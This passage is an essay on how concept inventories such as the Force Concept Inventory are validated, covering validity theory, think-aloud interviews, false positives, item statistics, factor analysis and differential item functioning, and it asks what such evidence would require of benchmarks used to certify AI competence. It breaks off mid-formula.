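# Concept inventory validation and what it would require of benchmarks used to certify AI competence

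## What a concept inventory is and what it means to validate a test

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of how well people understand a small set of scientific ideas. Its wrong options come from mistakes that students actually make. Physics teachers have used such tests since the early 1990s, mainly to find out whether a course has changed how students think. The tests have since spread to chemistry, biology, astronomy, materials science and mathematics, according to *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025).

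AI systems now take these tests and many others. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and people often read a high score as a sign that the system is competent in the subject. Specialists in educational testing have spent about seventy years working out what evidence justifies that kind of conclusion about a student. Concept inventories illustrate their methods well because the developers recorded what each wrong answer is supposed to reveal.

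### The Force Concept Inventory and one of its items

Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published the first test of this kind, now known as the FCI, in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). They wrote it because they were puzzled that students could recite Newton's laws but not apply them. The test covers the Newtonian idea of force and requires no mathematics. The 1992 version had 29 questions. The version now in use dates from 1995 and has 30, according to *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a page on PhysPort, a website that supplies physics teachers with tests. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students in introductory college physics could state Newton's third law at the start of the course, but their FCI answers indicated that fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

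An item is a test question together with its answer options. Each FCI item has one correct option and four wrong ones, which test developers call distractors. In one item, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and the student compares the forces that the two vehicles exert on each other. The correct option is that the forces are equal, which follows from Newton's third law. In one distractor the truck exerts the greater force, and in another the car does. In a third, the truck exerts a force on the car but the car exerts none on the truck. In the fourth, neither exerts any force, and the car gets crushed simply because it is in the way.

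Hestenes and colleagues listed 28 common misconceptions in a table and matched each to the answer options that suggest it. They linked both distractors in which the truck exerts the greater force to the belief that greater mass means greater force. They argued that students who hold this belief picture a collision as a struggle that the stronger party wins, and that some physics graduate students still hold it. They linked the distractor with no forces to the belief that obstacles do not push on things. The table has no entry for the option in which the car exerts the greater force. This is consistent with *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), which notes that distractors usually, though not always, rest on common misconceptions.

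A strong distractor is a wrong option chosen by many of the people who answer incorrectly. Strong distractors are the main feature of the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K), another physics inventory, whose items deal with graphs of position, velocity and acceleration against time. Beichner (1994), in *Testing student interpretation of kinematics graphs*, analysed the answers of 895 high-school and college students. Known difficulties included reading a graph as a picture of the motion and confusing the slope of a line with its height. Maries and Singh (2013), in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Teaching Assistants*, noted that many TUG-K items have strong distractors that match such difficulties. Zavala, Tejeda-Torres and colleagues (2017), in *Modifying the test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, later changed some distractors to match the most frequent student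 errors, added and removed items, and gave the revised test to 471 university students. The current version has 26 items.

Developers of later inventories follow much the same routine. They interview students who think aloud while answering, turn the wrong answers into distractors, and then try the test on many people, as *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) describes.

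### Validity belongs to an interpretation

A test's construct is the ability or understanding its developers want to measure. For the FCI it is the Newtonian concept of force, which Hestenes and colleagues divided into six parts: kinematics, Newton's three laws, the addition of forces, and the kinds of force. They held that a student needs all six. The construct is narrower than mechanics as a whole. The FCI has no items on the conservation of momentum or energy, as *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020) points out, and both are standard topics in a first mechanics course.

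Reliability is the consistency of scores. If a test is reliable, a student who has learned nothing in the meantime will get about the same score on another day, or on another set of similar items. Hestenes and colleagues pointed to seven professors' classes, with more than a thousand students in all, whose average scores on the FCI or its predecessor were nearly identical after conventional teaching. That is good evidence that class averages are consistent, but it doesn't show how much one student's score might change on a retake. Consistency is also not enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

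Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of test scores. This is in substance the definition in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a guide that, as NCME's *Testing Standards* explains, three American bodies publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, draw the consequence that validity does not reside in the test. The same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. (Some theorists would leave use out of the definition and ask only whether a test measures its construct.)

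Hestenes and colleagues recommended the FCI for judging how well a course had worked, but advised against using it to sort beginning high-school students into regular and honours classes, because it does not measure ability. The population matters too. PhysPort offers the FCI in more than thirty languages and warns that a test validated for one language and culture may not be valid for others.

Researchers have interpreted the same FCI score differently. In the 2015 evaluation of the FCI for different student groups, a score of around 60% or more counts as a sign of Newtonian understanding. Hestenes and colleagues put that threshold at 80%. They treated 60% as the level below which a student's grasp is too weak for effective problem solving, because classes averaging under 60% on the FCI did badly on a companion problem-solving test, the Mechanics Baseline. Regular high-school classes in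 Arizona, for example, averaged 48% on the FCI and 32% on the Baseline. A student who scores 65% therefore has a Newtonian understanding by the 2015 threshold but not by Hestenes's. Deciding which interpretation is right requires evidence for the particular claim, which further study of the items themselves cannot provide.

### Five sources of evidence

Early editions of the Standards divided validity into types. *Validating assessments* (Sireci and Padilla, 2014) traces the change from four types in 1954, to three from 1966 onwards (content, criterion and construct), to a single concept with five sources of evidence since 1999. The 2014 edition kept the five sources: what the test contains, the response processes of the people who take it, its internal structure, how its scores relate to other variables, and what consequences follow from using them.

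Evidence from test content usually comes from experts, who judge whether the items cover the construct. Sireci and Benítez describe a reading test for adults in Massachusetts. Experienced teachers used a six-point scale to rate how well each item measured its stated objective. About 73% of the items reached the required median rating of four, and the developers marked the rest for revision or removal.

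A response process is what a test taker does, mentally or computationally, between receiving an item and answering it. Researchers study it through interviews and through process data, which are records made during answering, such as eye movements, response times or spoken reasoning. Response processes can be hard to infer from the answers alone. Sireci and Benítez discuss a quality-of-life survey in which Spanish and Dutch respondents rated the importance of family. Interviews showed that the Spanish were thinking of their extended family and the Dutch of their household, so their ratings were not comparable.

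In a concept inventory, the response process matters most when the answer is right, because the answer may be a false positive, reached without the understanding that the item should detect. Hestenes and colleagues wrote question 19 of the 1992 version of their test to check whether students could add forces, but a suspiciously high share answered it correctly. They later realized that students could choose the right option by assuming that the stronger force overcomes the weaker one.

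Internal structure concerns how answers to different items relate to each other. If a test is supposed to measure several separate skills, answers to items on the same skill should correlate more strongly than answers to items on different skills. Sireci and Benítez cite a test of computational thinking whose developers expected several dimensions, but the answers supported only one. Internal structure also includes statistics on single items. The difficulty index is the proportion of test takers who answer an item correctly, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination is how well an item separates people with high total scores from people with low ones. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people from two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly despite equal overall ability. DIF analysis also works for questionnaires. Several items in an international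 student survey functioned differently in Spain and the United States. Experts who compared the two versions found that the English text of one item referred to reading about science in general, while the Spanish text referred to reading books.

To study relations to other variables, researchers compare test scores with something outside the test. For 178 students who had also taken a high-school equivalency exam, Massachusetts scores correlated with scores on that exam at about 0.7 in both reading and mathematics. Correlations across the two subjects were only 0.45 to 0.50. This pattern is expected if the tests measure reading and mathematics rather than just skill at taking exams.

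The last source is consequences, which are the effects of using the scores, including unintended ones. If a school judged its teachers by FCI results, some would teach the answers. Hestenes and colleagues anticipated this, writing that students can memorise the answers but that the answers mean little apart from the reasoning that leads to them.

The three associations are now revising the Standards. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the sixteen people in charge of the work. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that NCME members asked for guidance on AI and machine learning, among other topics. In spring 2026, AERA and NCME held three joint sessions on the proposed changes. The session on the foundations chapters, which contain the account of validity, took place on 10 April,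 according to the programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Another session covered the chapters on applications, including credentialing. NCME's June *President's Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall, and the August *President's Message* (2026) still described it as work in progress. In October, APA's comment portal had a draft resolution on child maltreatment but nothing on the Standards. This is only weak evidence that public comment had not begun, since AERA or NCME could be hosting the draft. The 2014 edition remains in use.

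### From answers to a decision

A pile of studies under five headings does not yet tell anyone whether a conclusion is sound. The studies have to fit together into what the measurement theorist Michael Kane called a validity argument. In Kane's account, the path from a test taker's answers to a decision consists of four inferences, each of which can fail on its own:

- Scoring leads from the answers to a score.
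- Generalization leads from that score to the score the test taker would get, on average, over all the similar items and occasions that the test samples.
- Extrapolation leads from performance on test items to the construct, or to performance outside the test.
- Decision leads from that conclusion to an action.

A student who answers 24 of the 30 FCI items correctly scores 80%. The scoring inference depends on the answer key and the conditions of the test. In 1992 Hestenes and colleagues decided to accept two answers to an item about air pressure, because hardly anyone at any level chose the better one. Their Harvard students took the test on computers that did not let them go back, and some noticed a mistake too late to correct it. Generalization concerns whether the student would also score about 80% on thirty new items of the same kind. Two of the original items concerned the belief that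 heavier objects fall faster, yet students did much better on the one that resembled what teachers usually discuss in class. A couple of items would therefore be a poor sample of what a student believes, and thirty are a better one.

Extrapolation is harder to justify. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students and found that those who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong option, but that students fairly often chose the correct option for non-Newtonian reasons. Hestenes and colleagues concluded that a score is an upper bound on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above 80%. This student's score is right at that threshold, so inferring an understanding of force is reasonable but a little shaky. Inferring an understanding of mechanics in general would require evidence about momentum and energy, which the FCI does not test. The decision might be whether the student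 is ready for a more advanced college course. Hestenes and colleagues thought the FCI could help with that, but probably together with the Mechanics Baseline or some other test.

Now suppose that a language model answers 27 of the same 30 items correctly, and someone concludes from its 90% score that it understands mechanics. To score the model, the tester needs a rule for turning its written output into one of five options, and another for handling different answers on a second run. Generalization is harder to justify than scoring. Hestenes and colleagues printed the whole inventory with their article, and the truck item appears on public web pages, so the items and their answers may have been in the model's training data. If so, 27 correct answers are weak evidence of how it would do on thirty new items. The remark about memorised answers applies to a model at least as well as to a student.

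The next step is extrapolation, where the evidence from students may not apply to a model. High FCI scores earned some trust because Swackhamer talked to students in a few physics classes and learned how they reached their answers. The distractors catch misunderstandings that are common among people. A model could misunderstand force in a way no student has, and no distractor would match that misunderstanding. The 1955 paper that introduced the term "construct" defined it as a "postulated attribute of people". It is quite possible that the model understands mechanics very well, but its 90% does not show this, and even a perfect FCI score would not be enough to show that anyone understands mechanics as a whole.

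The claim also does not include a decision. Nobody has specified what the model will do, such as tutor first-year students or check the loads on a bridge. Those two tasks require different evidence because mistakes in them do different amounts of harm. Certification is a decision, based on evidence such as a test score, that someone or something is competent for a stated task. What evidence would be needed at each of Kane's four steps before a benchmark score could be used to certify an AI system, and which of that evidence do the items in current benchmarks lack?

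## Interviews and expert review during test construction

Developers of concept inventories collect their first evidence about response processes while they are still writing the test, when a bad item is easy to replace. The work often takes years and goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers choose the concepts and write down what a student who understands them should be able to do.
2. They put open-ended questions about those concepts to students.
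3. They turn common mistakes in the answers into distractors.
4. Experts, usually people who teach the subject, check that the items are correct, clear and relevant.
5. Students think aloud in interviews while they answer the items.
6. The developers revise or drop items that students misread or answer correctly for wrong reasons.
7. They pilot the test, which means giving it to a large group, and return to an earlier step if the results look odd.

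The open-ended questions matter because students taking the finished test can choose only from the wrong answers it lists. Rebello and Zollman, in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, turned four FCI items back into open-ended questions. About the same percentage of students answered correctly in both formats, but a significant percentage of the open-ended answers matched none of the printed options, so the distractors on those items gave an incomplete picture of what the other students thought.

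Interviews are common in research on misconceptions. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) cites a review of 273 publications from 1980 to 2014, of which 53% used interviews and 32% used ordinary multiple-choice tests. Testing specialists in general have studied how people arrive at their answers much less often. *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) describes a review that found only 1.8% of the validation papers it covered examined response processes. The gap is large, though the two reviews counted different things.

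### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud interview, a student says what they are thinking while working on an item, which researchers call a concurrent report. In a retrospective report, the student answers first and explains afterwards. Jacqueline Leighton, in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), recommends concurrent reports for studying how people solve problems. A student who says afterwards that they set up an equation and solved for the unknown is giving a summary that may not match what they did.

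The interviewer should say very little during a concurrent report. Almost the only prompt Leighton allows is a reminder to keep talking when a student has been silent for more than ten seconds, and students are told at the start to expect it. When the aim is to learn how someone understands a text, she also lets the interviewer ask what the student meant or ask for more detail, during the task or after it. Developers of concept inventories need to know both how students understand an item and how they reason about it, since a student can misread an item or can read it correctly and reason badly.

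To code the interviews, researchers write down the steps they expect a student to take. At least two trained raters then compare each transcript with those steps, scoring each statement 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a full match. Researchers report how well the raters agree, often with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If nobody knows what steps to expect, researchers can build the coding categories from the transcripts instead.

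Coding still involves judgement. Hull, Yasuda and Mae (2024), in *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory*, coded ten students' answers to four FCI items about a rocket in space. They classed three of the 26 correct answers as false positives. One was a guess ("Somehow, I just think this is the answer"). On another item, the same student chose the right path for the rocket by adding its sideways motion to the upward force of the engine. Taken literally, this reasoning is wrong, because a force and a velocity cannot be added. The student may have meant the upward velocity that the engine had produced, which would be correct. The researchers coded the answer as a false positive because they had decided to code only what students said.

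An older and more general objection to the method is that speaking might change how people think, and that their reports might leave out steps or include steps that never happened. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people who explain their own behaviour often offer a plausible theory about it instead of remembering what happened. In the studies they reviewed, people were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them.

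The standard reply is Ericsson and Simon's (1980) *Verbal Reports as Data*, which argues that people can report what they are paying attention to at the time without changing the course of their thinking, even if they first have to put an image into words. If an interviewer asks about something they were not attending to, such as their motives, they have to work out an answer. This adds a new mental task and can produce a false report. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports that critics had collected. Leighton gives the example of a card-sorting experiment in which people's descriptions of the rule they were following seemed unrelated to how they sorted the cards because they had misunderstood the rules. In a later study with clearer rules, participants described the rule correctly in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

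This is a good answer to the objection that people invent their reports, provided that interviewers follow the procedure, but a weaker answer to the objection that people leave steps out. Ericsson and Simon noted that practised thinking becomes automatic and leaves few intermediate steps to report, which is one reason to interview students on items they find moderately hard. The evidence on whether speaking changes performance is mixed. In an experiment with four tasks, thinking aloud altered people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles, and it generally slowed them down. Retrospective reports showed a lot of forgetting or fabrication on all four tasks. On a verbal test of reflective thinking, however, people who thought aloud performed about as well as a control group.

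### The Quantum Computing Conceptual Survey

Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, describe how they built the Quantum Computing Conceptual Survey (QCCS), a 20-item test for introductory courses. In 2021 they surveyed instructors, received 27 usable responses, and interviewed six of the respondents. A second survey in 2022 received 63 responses. A topic qualified for the test only if at least 80% of instructors of introductory courses either assessed it or assumed that students already knew it. The team defined the construct as the ability to reason about the representations, properties and evolution of systems of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. They then listed about twenty things a student should be able to do.

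Six instructors reviewed this list and the draft items in autumn 2023. Some did research in the field, and others had taught themselves the material to teach it. They pointed out that physicists and computer scientists tend to order and number qubits differently. The team restructured or removed several items that would have favoured one convention.

The test went through four pilot versions:

| Version | Term | Students | What the team changed afterwards |
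|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Autumn 2023 | 271 | Replaced 24 mostly open-ended items with 20 closed ones, using common student difficulties as distractors |
| 2.0 | Spring 2024 | 621 | Refined items after interviews and restructured a few completely |
| 2.1 | Autumn 2024 | 345 | Made small changes to six items and a larger change to one |
| 2.2 | Spring and autumn 2025 | 777 | Nothing so far; this is the current version |

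Meyer, Pollock and colleagues (2026) held six think-aloud interviews on the first version of their quantum computing test and thirty on the second. Item 15 needed more revision and discussion than the other 19 items combined, and they describe its history in *Assessing student learning in quantum computing*.

The item concerns a CNOT gate, an operation on two qubits that flips the second (the target) if the first (the control) is 1. In version 2.0 the control starts in a superposition, an equal combination of 0 and 1. The gate entangles the two qubits, so that neither has a definite state of its own, and a device then measures the target. The student has to choose whether the circuit has no effect on the control, changes it in a way that depends on the measurement result (the correct answer), or changes it in a way that doesn't depend on the result.

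Even this wording was the result of interviews. Students who saw an earlier draft were unsure what counted as an "effect", and some could not tell from the diagram whether the measurement came before or after the state they had to describe. But with the new wording, among the lower two-thirds of students, those with better overall scores were no more likely to answer correctly. The weakest students often guessed the right option, while middling students were more likely to choose "no effect".

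*Can a CNOT Gate Affect the Control Qubit?* (Plueger, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29 of the thirty interviews. Students answered each question without interruption before the interviewer asked anything. On this item, 16 of the 29 chose the correct option, but only two of them said unprompted that the gate itself changes the control before any measurement. Some of the other 14 may have known this and not mentioned it. Twelve students relied on the rule that a CNOT gate never changes its control, which is true when the control is 0 or 1 but can fail for a superposition. The interviews showed the developers that "no effect" attracted students with a specific misunderstanding, as a distractor should, and that students could reach the correct option without working out the control's state before the measurement.

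The team therefore split the item into two parts, one about the control's state before the measurement and one about its state afterwards. Only 3% of students got both right. The correct answer to the first part was "none of these", and interviews indicated that students who had rejected every other option doubted themselves rather than choose it. In version 2.2 the team added an option stating that the control's state cannot be written as that of a single qubit. This time 23% of students got both parts right, and the proportion rose steadily with their score on the rest of the test. Experienced researchers had written and discussed every version but did not foresee how students would react to "none of these".

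The published timeline shows no interviews on the final wording. The evidence for that wording comes mainly from the answers of 777 students, whose most popular wrong answers match known misunderstandings. Revision also narrowed the test, leaving four of the original objectives without any items, including telling a superposition apart from ordinary randomness. The team dropped objectives because of instructors' comments or because all the items written for them had performed badly.

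### How often correct answers hide wrong reasoning

Interviews like these can establish that students read an item as intended and that some choose a distractor for the expected reason, but not how often this happens in a large group. The QCCS interviewees were volunteers, and about half were master's or doctoral students, compared with less than a third in the final pilot. Plueger and colleagues did not check agreement between raters and warn against generalising from their counts.

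Interviews are hard to replace with a method that works for hundreds of students. Confidence ratings are not enough, because a student can be sure of a correct answer and have the wrong reason for it, as *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* notes. Asking the same question twice is not enough either. In *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory*, 449 students answered an identical sub-item twice on one page. About 4% changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one and 2% did the reverse. Most students were therefore consistent, but a student who firmly held a wrong reason would be consistent too.

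In 2010, physics education researchers in Japan used a better method, asking 16 students to complete the FCI and then explain each answer. They found clearly wrong reasoning behind correct answers to three of the 30 questions. In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed. The two vehicles exert equal forces on each other because of Newton's third law, but some students thought the forces were equal because the speed was constant. They would presumably get the wrong answer if the car were speeding up. In question 7, a ball is swinging in a circle when its string breaks. Some students correctly chose a straight path, but only because they thought a force was pushing the ball that way.

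The researchers then wrote sub-questions, each testing one idea that the original question requires. For question 7, they asked for the direction of the force on the ball just after the string breaks, and separately for the direction of its velocity. If a student answers the original question correctly but gets any of its sub-questions wrong, the correct answer counts as a false positive. *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,110 valid responses from students at four Japanese universities who took the FCI with ten sub-questions. The sub-questions covered the three suspect questions (6, 7 and 16) and, for comparison, question 5, where the interviews had revealed no such reasoning.

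Among students who scored 15 out of 30, the false-positive rates were 11% on question 5, 57% on question 6, 62% on question 7 and 55% on question 16. These are percentages of all students with that score, including those who got the question wrong, so the rates among correct answers are at least as high. False positives on the four questions added an average of nearly two unearned points to these students' scores, but made up only about 2% of a perfect score.

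The exact rates depend on the counting rule, which treats a student who understands the physics but slips on one sub-question as a false positive. Such slips push the rates up, while correct answers to the sub-questions given for wrong reasons push them down. Yasuda and colleagues expected the second error to be more common, but they did not measure either. The sub-questions for the three suspect items came from wrong reasons that Japanese students had given in interviews, so a student or language model with a different misunderstanding might pass them all.

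The high rates can't be assumed to hold for the whole FCI, because the researchers picked three of the four questions for already looking suspicious. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues extrapolated from question 5 to estimate the error on the 26 questions without sub-questions, and concluded that a true score can be less than half the raw score. One question is weak evidence about 26 others, and the 2018 figures give a safer minimum.

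An error cancels out when teachers compare a class's scores before and after a course only if it stays constant, and the false-positive rate on some Force Concept Inventory questions does not seem to. *Validating Two Questions in the Force Concept Inventory with Subquestions* (Yasuda and Taniguchi, 2013), a study of 111 people, found that the rates on questions 7 and 16 differed significantly between those who had studied the material and those who had not yet done so. *Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions* (Yasuda and Taniguchi, 2017), with about five hundred respondents, found the same for all three suspect questions. Part of the change in a class's score on those questions may therefore reflect a change in the number of false positives.

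## Statistics of student answers

Interviews and sub-questions take a lot of work per student. Much of the evidence about concept inventories therefore comes from a table of the options students chose, with one row per student and one column per item.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest statistic is the difficulty index:

p = (number of students who answer the item correctly) / (number of students who take it)

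Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory*, follow the common advice that p, the fraction of students who answer an item correctly, should lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An item that nearly everyone gets right or wrong does little to tell students apart. To measure discrimination, meaning how well an item separates high scorers from low scorers, they rank students by total score and subtract p among the bottom 27% from p among the top 27%. A difference below 0.2 is a warning sign that the item discriminates poorly.

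The item-total correlation measures discrimination using every student:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the mean total score of the students who answered the item correctly, M₀ is the mean total score of those who did not, s is the standard deviation of all total scores, and p is the difficulty index. The value of r lies between −1 and 1. If it is negative, students who do well on the test tend to get this item wrong, and the developer should check the answer key and the wording. Researchers often leave the item out of the total before calculating r, since otherwise the item correlates partly with itself.

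Both measures depend on the group that took the test. Item response theory tries to separate the student from the item by modelling the chance of a correct answer as a curve. In the two-parameter version the curve is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular student answers a particular item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. θ is the student's ability, which the model estimates from all of the student's answers, usually on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A hard item has a high b but a low p. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

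Traxler and colleagues fitted this model to 4,716 FCI tests that students at a large American university took at the end of a mechanics course. Item 25 asks about the force on a box that moves at constant speed. For men it had a = 1.72 and b = −0.17. The formula gives a man one standard deviation below average a 19% chance of answering correctly, an average man 57%, and a man one standard deviation above average 88%. Item 29, about the forces on an office chair, had a = 0.09 and b = −18.4, which gives the weaker man 83% and the stronger one 85%. Most students got item 29 right, but we can learn almost nothing from their answers about how well they did on the rest of the test.

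A third parameter can represent guessing by setting a floor below which P never falls. Wang and Bao fitted such a model to 2,802 FCI tests taken before instruction. For most items, the floor was below 0.2, the chance of picking the right answer at random from five options. That makes sense for a test with strong distractors, because students who lack the Newtonian idea often prefer a particular wrong answer to a random guess.

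The recommended range for p is hard to meet when teachers give the same test before and after a course. In the main sample of Traxler and colleagues, six items were too hard before the course and thirteen were too easy after it.

### What the wrong answers add

All these statistics treat an answer as either right or wrong. Distractor analysis also uses which wrong option a student chose. Klein, Lichtenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Visual attention while solving the test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, gave the TUG-K to 115 upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland while tracking their eye movements. The hardest item, item 1, asks which of five graphs shows the greatest change in a quantity, and students have to compare the areas under the graphs to answer it.

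| Option | Share of all students | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 34% | |
| B | 12% | 18% |
| C | 1% | 2% |
| D | 13% | 20% |
| E | 40% | 61% |

If the students who got the item wrong had been guessing, each distractor would have received about 16% of all answers, but E received 40%. Many of these students probably made the same mistake, so a teacher who finds out what it was can correct it for a large part of the class. C is nearly useless, because only one student chose it and that could have been a slip. It doesn't make guessing much harder either, since almost everyone can rule it out. With 115 students, chance could easily explain the gap between E and the correct answer, but not the gap between E and D.

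The popularity of a wrong answer does not by itself identify the mistake behind it. Klein and colleagues can identify the mistake for item 4 of the same test, where 38% of students chose the correct option and 36% chose E, the number a student gets by calculating the area of a rectangle instead of a triangle. Students were fairly confident on this item, at 70% on average. On item 6, four distractors each drew between 6% and 11% of students, so the wrong answers don't point to any one misunderstanding.

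The next check is how students' choices change with total score. The share choosing the correct option should rise steadily, and few of the best students should choose any one distractor. The share choosing a distractor based on a misconception need not fall steadily, because the weakest students may spread their answers over several options, while middling students have learned enough to settle on one wrong idea. This happened with "no effect" in the quantum computing item about the CNOT gate. If a distractor becomes more popular among the very best students, the item may be ambiguous or the key may be wrong. We cannot rule this out for option E of item 1, because the percentages for that item cover all 115 students together. Morris and colleagues plotted the share of students choosing each FCI option against total score, using data from more than 4,500 students.

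The strongest distractor in one group may not be the strongest in another. When university students took the revised TUG-K, the most popular wrong answer to item 1 was D, not E. The German and Swiss students were younger and worked from a German translation, and either difference might explain the change.

### The dispute over what the FCI measures

Correlations between items can also be evidence about the test as a whole. If students' knowledge divides into the six parts that Hestenes and colleagues listed, the items should fall into six groups, with strong correlations within each group. Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such groups. It uses the correlations between all pairs of items to identify a few underlying variables, called factors, that could have produced them. In the usual model, a student's result on an item is a weighted sum of the student's values on the factors,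 plus an error specific to that item.

Huffman and Heller used factor analysis in 1995 to look for the six parts of the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). They found only two factors among 145 high-school students, which they called Newton's third law and kinds of forces, and only the second of these among 750 university students. They concluded that the items appeared "only loosely related to each other" and that teachers should be cautious about assuming that the FCI measures understanding of a force concept.

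Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, answered that the six parts describe Newton's theory and were never meant to describe how students think. Most of the students in the factor analysis were not Newtonian thinkers, so there was no reason for their answers to group into those six parts. The total score could still measure how close a student had come to the theory. They estimated that a Newtonian thinker misses fewer than three questions, and they raised the threshold for mastery from 80% in 1992 to 85%. They also guaranteed that the answers of a group of physics professors would cluster almost perfectly around a single factor, with almost perfect correlations between all the questions.

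The point about the six parts is a good one, but the guarantee is wrong, for a reason that came out in the next round. Heller and Huffman looked at 103 university students who had scored above 85%. Only 22 of the 300 correlations they could calculate were above 0.19, and they argued that even a high score does not show a coherent concept of force. Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, objected to the statistic. For two items scored right or wrong, the correlation is

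r = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

where n₁₁ is the number of students who got both items right, n₀₀ the number who got both wrong, n₁₀ the number who got only the first right and n₀₁ the number who got only the second right. Suppose that 499 out of 500 students get both right and one gets both wrong. Then r = 1. If instead one student misses the first item and a different student misses the second, r = −0.002. If nobody makes a mistake, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

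Low correlations among high scorers are therefore expected whether or not their understanding is coherent, so the data from the 103 students do not settle the question. But physics professors would also make so few mistakes that most of the correlations would be undefined or close to zero, and the clustering that Hestenes and Halloun had guaranteed would not appear.

Later researchers had more data and found more factors. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of 2,150 students that favoured five factors and one of 427 students that favoured five before instruction and six after. Its own analysis of 4,716 students favoured nine. Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for when to stop adding factors. Huffman and Heller used a strict rule that required each new factor to explain at least another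 5–10% of the variation in the answers.

Some of the factors also have little to do with physics. The FCI has blocks of items that share one description, such as four about the same rocket, and pairs of items that require nearly the same reasoning. Stewart and colleagues showed that both features produce factors. After they removed the repeated material, 18 items and six factors remained, but the factors did not match the divisions of Newtonian mechanics. One factor combined items on the third law with two unrelated items.

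They then tried models that specified in advance which principles each item requires. The best one kept Newton's first and second laws separate and fitted the answers better than the structure proposed in 1992. It also had a general factor affecting every item, and removing that factor worsened the fit far more than any change they made to the list of principles. Eaton and Willoughby (2018) tested three prespecified structures, including the one from 1992, on answers from 20,822 students. All three fitted acceptably, but the 1992 structure was much less stable than the other two in smaller samples. These results conflict less than they seem to, because several strongly correlated factors are hard to distinguish from a single factor.

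Researchers now broadly agree that a single factor accounts for most of the variation in FCI scores, and *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) describes this finding as fairly robust. It supports reporting a total score, but gives much less support to reporting six separate scores for each student. The number of smaller factors is still unsettled. In 1995, both sides already thought that the FCI was useful for evaluating courses and that teachers should be careful about using it to judge individual students.

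It is still unclear whether the dominant factor represents a grasp of the Newtonian force concept, a general facility with physics questions, or some of each. Factor analysis can show that answers vary together, but not why. *Model Analysis*, which presents a different method for studying students' ideas, notes that most techniques of this kind assume that students apply what they know consistently, and often score answers only as right or wrong. A student who thinks in Newtonian terms about one situation but not another violates the assumption of consistency. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* rejects factor analysis partly for this reason. It also argues that its concepts are too entangled to separate, since nobody can understand aerodynamic lift without understanding drag.

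### Items that work differently for different groups

In one of the earlier factor analyses of the FCI, items 21, 22, 23 and 27 formed a factor. Three of them belong to the block about the rocket, which may fully explain the factor, but men also did far better than women on all four. Traxler and colleagues suggested that gender might have influenced the factor structure.

A difference in success rates is not enough to show differential item functioning (DIF), because one group may know more physics. In symbols, with ability held equal, DIF means:

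P(correct | ability, group 1) ≠ P(correct | ability, group 2)

The Mantel-Haenszel method uses the total score as the measure of ability. The researcher sorts students by total score k and counts four numbers at each score: Cₖ and Wₖ, the students in the reference group who answered the item correctly and wrongly, and cₖ and wₖ, the same for the comparison group. With Nₖ for all the students at that score, the combined odds ratio is

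OR = Σ(Cₖwₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(Wₖcₖ/Nₖ)

where Σ means adding up over all the scores. Suppose that among students with 20 points, 60 men answer an item correctly and 20 wrongly, while 10 women answer correctly and 10 wrongly. The odds are 3 to 1 for the men and 1 to 1 for the women, so the ratio at this score is 3. An item without DIF has a ratio of about 1. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale, Δ = −2.35 × ln(OR), where ln is the natural logarithm. It counts values of Δ beyond ±1.5 as large DIF, which means that one group's odds are at least 1.9 times the other's.

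The logistic-regression method fits an equation to the answers:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃XG

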